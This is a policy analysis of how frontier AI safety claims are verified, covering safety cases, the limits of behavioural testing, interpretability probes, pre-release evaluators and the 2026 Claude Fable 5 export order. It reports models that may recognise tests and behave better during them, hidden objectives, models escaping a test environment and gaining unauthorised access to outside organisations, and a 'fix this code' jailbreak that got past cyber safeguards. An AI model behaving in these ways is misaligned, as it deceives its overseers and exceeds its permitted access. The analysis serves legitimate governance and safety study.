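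The last assumption is easy to get wrong, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers showed. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Neither case involved stolen weights, but both show that a documented safeguard can be missing in practice. If a company knows of no theft, that is also weak evidence that none occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

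### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is useful because the developer must state the assumptions that connect each test to the conclusion, so critics can challenge them one at a time. Anthropic published an early document of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues), in October 2025. The report concludes that there is a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, would contribute to a catastrophe.

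Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a more elaborate argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects it in all situations and that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the safeguards reduce the risk by only 60%, so the argument depends mostly on the first claim.

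Anthropic gives four reasons for the first claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. It says each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they fail independently, but here a single fault could undermine at least two of them. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, the results for the current models are less reliable, and so is Anthropic's impression of the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

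In October 2026, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

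The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. It rests on the models' limited capabilities, so it gets weaker with every improvement. If good training or strong safeguards had made the models safe, some of that safety might carry over to the next model. METR's other review found that models from the same period may already have crossed a warning threshold for automated research, so the argument from limited capability may not last long.

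Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. Developers' claims about losing control of AI are, in Cotra's view, too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure the risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic show how hard it is to publish the best evidence when it is commercially sensitive. Even so, a safety case at least makes a developer's claim more specific, which makes it easier to hold the developer to it.

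### Can behavioural tests support what laws ask for?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from May, makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe, but outside evaluators mostly see only a model's outputs. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same outputs as a model that never had one, so even careful testing of outputs cannot establish that the objective is absent.

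Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks and found none for which evaluators, with the access they normally have, could check every kind of claim involved. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questions for AI systems, came closest because it focuses on properties that show up in outputs, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

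The point about identical outputs is correct, but it applies fully only to a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Let *h* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and let *s* be the chance that a model with one would pass the test anyway. If models without one always pass, the chance that a model has a hidden objective after it passes is

*hs* / (*hs* + 1 − *h*).

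Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden objective, *h*, is 10%. If such a model is certain to pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and if it would pass one time in ten, to about 1%. So a pass is some evidence against a hidden objective unless concealment always works. But nobody has a good estimate of *s*, the chance that a model with a hidden objective passes, which probably rises as models get better at recognising tests. A developer can therefore reasonably say that its tests have lowered the risk, but not by how much.

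Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about what laws demand. They inferred what each legal text assumes about the technology, and checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text. California's SB 53, one of those four, does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply while outsiders still cannot verify its claims. The greater danger may be that a foreign ministry or a customer takes compliance as proof of safety. As a remedy, they sensibly propose that legal texts distinguish claims that behavioural tests can settle from those they cannot.

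Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that partial evidence is still useful for ranking models and detecting gross failures. AISI's test of Mythos 5 detected one such failure. Earlier tests had also given some warning of the incidents with Anthropic's models. Anthropic attributes those incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both traits in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's test results. The warning did not prevent the incidents, but this was hardly a flaw in the tests that revealed the traits.

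Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this reply. They consider behavioural tests adequate for many claims with moderate consequences, and they say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models. Rankings can help a customer choose the better behaved of two models, but they are of limited use in release decisions. A safety claim is a claim that a risk is below a stated level, and the risk from the better model may still be above it. If newer models recognise tests more often, even the ranking may be partly wrong.

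### What looking inside a model can add

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. It appeals to evaluators because internal activity might reveal deception that a model's answers do not.

One common tool is the linear probe. Researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers (activations) while it gives honest and deceptive answers. They then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on new answers. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu also describe a blind exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data, although that comparison does not separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data.

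These are good results, but a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem for everyday monitoring. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, a probe that catches 95% of deception would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. The probe could help select answers for closer review, but a developer that blocked every flagged answer would annoy many users by withholding honest answers.

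A probe may also be detecting something that happened to accompany deception in the researchers' examples, rather than deception itself. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the most serious objection to their own proposal to add internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside evaluators already run. They would require three kinds of evidence to agree. Besides using the probe, researchers would alter particular activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during it. Outside checkers would repeat the work on secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden from them.

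At present this is practical only for models much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Seth and Sankarapu think that checkers could run probes and limited versions of the second experiment on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is still out of reach for models with more than 405 billion.

Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, has also lowered its ambitions. Lindsey (December 2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to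 be a primary line of defence. They can reveal problems that a developer's other tests missed, but finding none does not show that the model is safe.

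## How outsiders check a model before release

Developers produce most of the evidence for their own safety claims, and they have a stake in the result. In a pre-release check, outsiders test the model or review the developer's evidence. The value of the check depends largely on what the developer lets them see and what happens if they find a problem.

### The steps of a check

A check begins when the developer tells an evaluator about an upcoming model. In most countries no law requires this, so the developer chooses which models to submit and at what stage of training. An evaluator who receives an early version may approve a model quite different from the one customers later use. A good agreement would therefore require the developer to resubmit the model after any substantial further training, such as the training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

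The two sides then agree on how much access the evaluator gets. An evaluator with only prompt access types requests and reads answers, much as a customer does. That is enough to look for jailbreaks but poorly suited to measuring dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. HPCwire reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI have agreed to give such versions to CAISI, the US government's evaluator.

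An evaluator who has a model's weights can also train the model to be more dangerous, as a thief might, or look for signs of deception in its activations. Checking some claims also requires documents and interviews with staff. For example, someone with the right logs might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. But the developer usually decides which documents to hand over, so it can influence the conclusion without interfering in any test.

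Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, never defines the term. Some security researchers who test models say they do not know what kind of access they have received.

Outside evaluators usually have little time to test a model before release. Under a US framework from June 2026, the government gets up to 30 days with a model. That is long enough for automated tests but probably too short for a careful study of whether novices can do laboratory work with the model's help. If the developer has already fixed a launch date and hands the model over late, the evaluator has to rush the tests or skip them.

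The evaluator may need the developer's computers and engineers to run its tests, and the developer may be able to watch. If the developer records the evaluator's prompts, it learns the test questions, and its next model may do well on them for that reason alone.

The evaluator then writes a report, and the developer normally sees a draft so that it can correct errors and ask for the removal of details that would help attackers. The developer may also remove material that is merely embarrassing or, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment, commercially sensitive. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its wording without being asked.

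Finally, in the United States and Britain, the developer decides whether to release the model, even if the evaluator objects. Unless the evaluator can publish its findings, customers may never learn that it objected.

### Who checks now

The table compares the main bodies that check frontier models. It includes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

| Body | Can it compel access? | Can it block a release? | Can it publish findings? |
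|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No, it relies on agreements | No | Yes, but it does some of its testing in classified settings |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | No, it relies on agreements | No | Yes, apart from sensitive details |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Yes, and it can fine a developer that refuses | Yes, within the EU, if it has legal grounds | Yes, apart from business secrets |
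| California, under SB 53 | No, but it can require reports | No | Developers publish their own reports, and the state summarises incidents |
| Private auditors such as METR | No | No | Only as far as their agreement with the developer allows |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Yes, for the same services | It publishes lists of registered services, without test results |

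In May 2026 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer had volunteered for pre-release tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported. That is impressive participation for a body that cannot require it, but a developer that dislikes the results can stop taking part.

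President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to make AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for American organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks to get. It bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

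A draft from May had allowed 90 days for review. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies worried such a long review would delay their products or prevent them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. PBS reported that Trump called off a planned signing of that draft and told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, according to The Next Web. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result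 a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments.

"Licensing" overstates the order, but a company that wants government contracts has a strong reason to volunteer. RUSI adds that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train for them, but a much weaker case for keeping the procedure secret too. A foreign bank that hears a model has been through US review cannot tell what the reviewers looked for or whether a bad result would have changed anything.

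Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement. It depends on the goodwill of developers and, as the White House's short-lived request in September showed, of the US government. It can test open-weight models without permission, but usually only after the weights are published, when a bad result can no longer stop the release.

### Legal powers

The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

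In July, the Commission set out what access means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. Few evaluators working under voluntary agreements with developers could expect similar terms.

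Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch, and the Commission needs a reason to step in, so many models may reach customers before any European official has tested them.

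Giving an evaluator strong powers can also make developers less open with it. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company might tell AISI about a weakness that it would not volunteer to an office that can fine it. Having both a regulator and an evaluator that relies on voluntary access may work best, as long as the second can publish what it finds.

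California relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

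Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. Companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and tries to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues rightly want California to strengthen its evaluators. SB 53 gives no state body the right to test a model, so the state has so far relied much more on trusting companies than on verifying their evidence.

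China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, registration works much like permission to launch. Officials can also inspect a service, and the company must then explain its training data and provide technical help.

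However, these measures mostly address unlawful content, including political content, and issues such as privacy and discrimination. A model could satisfy them and still be very good at hacking. They also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally. Registration in China is therefore weak evidence of safety for a foreign user worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

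### What a pass is worth

Passing a safety test can make a model less likely to be unsafe, even if the test makes mistakes. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of unsafe models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. It passes 10 of the 50 unsafe models and 855 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 1.2%.

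More generally, let *p* be the chance that a model is unsafe before the test, *c* the share of unsafe models that the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If the test catches only 20% of unsafe models, 40 of them pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance that a model that passes is unsafe is about 4.5%, down from 5% before the test. A developer could truthfully announce that an independent evaluator had passed its model, but customers would learn almost nothing about its safety from that.

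The difference can decide whether a release is justified. In the earlier example of a model that nobody could switch off for two years, the chance that it was unsafe had to be below 4%. Only the better test gets the developer under that limit. If the harm were 99 times the benefit, the limit would be 1%, and even the better test would leave the chance slightly above it.

The better test may still be worth using even though most of the models that fail it, 95 out of 135, are safe. If the developers would otherwise have released every model, permanently withholding the 135 avoids the harm from 40 unsafe models but loses the benefits of 95 safe ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe release does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a safe release does good. If developers can fix or retest the models that fail, the loss is smaller.

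Developers can abuse retesting, though. If a developer keeps resubmitting an unsafe model with superficial changes, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the model has an almost 50% chance of passing within three attempts. If every developer can try three times, the share of passing models that are unsafe rises from 1.2% to about 2.5%. Evaluators should therefore disclose how many versions they tested and ask what the developer changed after a failure.

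Nobody knows what share of dangerous flaws real pre-release checks catch. Evaluators could estimate it by testing models in which other researchers had planted such flaws, although real flaws may be harder to find. Giving evaluators more access to the model should raise the share. An evaluator who can only prompt the model for a few days may well catch closer to 20% than 80%, at least of the flaws that the model hides.

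### Europe's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The EU's first serious use of its powers concerns incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Commission is also looking at incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

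The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked about outside evaluation and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, among other things.

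*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December, or that this could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, which Bloomberg's sources say address, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. It has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its annual sales.

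Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies at all. Article 2(8), which the evaluator Apollo Research quotes in its analysis of the Act, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawmakers did not want to undermine research, according to Recital 25 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so on a plain reading the exemption fits them well.

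But the exemption applies only before a model is on the market or in service, so it would not obviously cover further tests of a model that customers were already using. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase seems to refer more to planned trials than to tests that reach real systems by accident. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may rely on this duty and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

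Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, tries to reconcile these provisions. On this reading, research and testing before a company starts using a model internally are probably exempt. The Act applies once internal use begins, unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. Pistillo acknowledges that the question remains open. The distinction would also be hard to apply, since some staff may use a model for ordinary coding while others are still testing it.

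The Commission's argument seems stronger if it focuses on what a company's risk assessment should have covered than if it tries to regulate the test itself. Much depends on facts that are not public, such as which versions of the models were already on sale. If the exemption protects the companies, the Act will be weakest at the stage when developers deliberately turn safeguards off. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

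### What checking costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the developer of a leading closed model waits 30 days, it loses roughly a third of its three-month lead over open models. The wait may also hold up defenders, because the US order gives the government its 30 days before trusted partners get the model. If five governments each wanted 30 days in turn, a model would be released five months late. They could avoid most of that delay by testing at the same time, which is one reason the US government's wish to test before AISI mattered.

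Checking can also leak secrets. Every copy of the weights held outside the company could be stolen, and an evaluator's notes on how to break a model's safeguards are valuable to attackers. The Commission has to consider an outside expert's security before appointing them. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own servers, but then the developer can watch them more easily. Foreign governments have a different worry about the American arrangement. The NSA may get a month with a powerful hacking model before anyone else outside the company, and it spies on other countries as well as protecting US systems.

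Evaluators are scarce as well. Before enforcement began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, but most of its members have other jobs in academia. Developers also recruit from the same small group. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

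This shortage makes independence harder to protect. A private auditor may rely on developers for fees or free computing time, and even one that takes no money needs continued access from them. Public funding and a legal right of access would remove much of this dependence. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Applying that test strictly will exclude some of the people who know most about checking frontier models, but a looser approach may let developers' recent contractors judge their work.

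## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### From release to return

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the two governments, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection. Another person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the government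 had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials.

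The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could also affect people who had never opened Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a sales or coding tool might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models without anyone noticing. The letter did not restrict Americans,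 but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter did not mention Fable 5, but it covered the approved institutions' foreign employees. A French engineer at one of those institutions could therefore use Mythos 5, while France's cybersecurity agency could not.

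The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit the remaining Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad.

### A new use of export law

Export controls usually apply to things that change hands, such as chips or technical plans, but Fable 5's weights never left the servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

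One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology. That risk does not easily explain a ban on Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The order lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether it was lawful.

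### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused, but when they typed "fix this code", it wrote patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

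Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

These comparisons are the best public evidence in the dispute, and they favour Anthropic. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, removing Fable 5 achieves very little. But the comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's examples, which Anthropic called relatively simple. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is much better than those rivals at finding difficult flaws. The comparisons therefore don't show whether "fix this code" would also work on code with flaws that the other models would miss.

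*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed the best tools available. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not yet read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what the researchers had found.

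### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Most of the explanation came from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

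The same official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. This is a different concern from the jailbreak, which a new classifier might address without making government systems any more secure. If weak government systems were the main worry, the order was a response to the model's capabilities, and the Amazon report mattered mostly because it cast doubt on the safeguards.

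Others suspected that the order had little to do with Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report can't fully explain the order.

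The administration was also in a political dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether security was the real motive for the order. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, gives the jailbreak, the Korean company and the Pentagon dispute as rival explanations and doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

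The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month, so hostility alone is not a convincing explanation. Two White House offices wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed the government's request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. General release followed on 9 July, after White House clearance, according to the schedule reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

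OpenAI's other users therefore waited about two weeks, even though OpenAI was under no export-control order. The company may have agreed anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused.

### What changed before access returned

The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks nearly every use of the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government issued its order.

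The classifier may have made little difference to attackers. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Blocking the technique matters only if Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 could not.

The change also hurt honest users, because the classifier blocks harmless coding work more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and after Fable 5 returned, complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

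Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for government tests.

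These promises may have mattered more to the government than the classifier did. Early access to later models gives officials a chance to object before a launch, but it does not make Fable 5 safer. A foreign customer could not tell from the model's return how much the risk had fallen, or whether the government had mainly gained more influence over the next release.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

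AISI had already found a weakness that looks more serious than Amazon's. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic reported this in the document it published with the model. Two governments had tested Fable 5, and one had found a substantial weakness, but nobody had agreed how serious a weakness had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

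Anthropic proposed a scale for judging this, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four questions about a jailbreak, and the last column of the table applies them to the Amazon technique.

| Question | Low score | High score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how much does it add to an attacker's existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparisons are right |
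| Breadth: how many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack | Perhaps moderate, since it exposed several flaws but produced only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of use in an attack: how much work does an attacker still have to do? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Mixed, since the prompt is simple but the researchers' scripts took several manual steps |
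| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Specialists found it and kept it secret | It is public or easy to guess | High, at least once the press had printed it |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level, for example if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

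On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to the shutdown would score 0 out of 4. If Fable 5 gave attackers even slightly more help than other tools do, the other three scores would count, and at least one of them is high. The result depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which was made by the developer of the jailbroken model.

Because the score measures the gain over existing tools, it can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This way of scoring is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but like the marginal-risk argument for open weights, it can hide a rise in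 the total danger.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity themselves. One of CNAS's own four criteria is "depth", which is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. This is a useful addition because real attacks usually take many steps. CNAS is also right that someone other than the developer should do the scoring, although foreign governments may not regard the NSA as neutral.

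In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale would at least have given Anthropic and the government a specific question to settle in June, namely whether Fable 5 had done anything that other models could not. Repeating Amazon's prompts on a few rival models should take days rather than weeks. A short pause for that test would have been much easier to defend than an 18-day ban without published evidence.

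### How allies reacted

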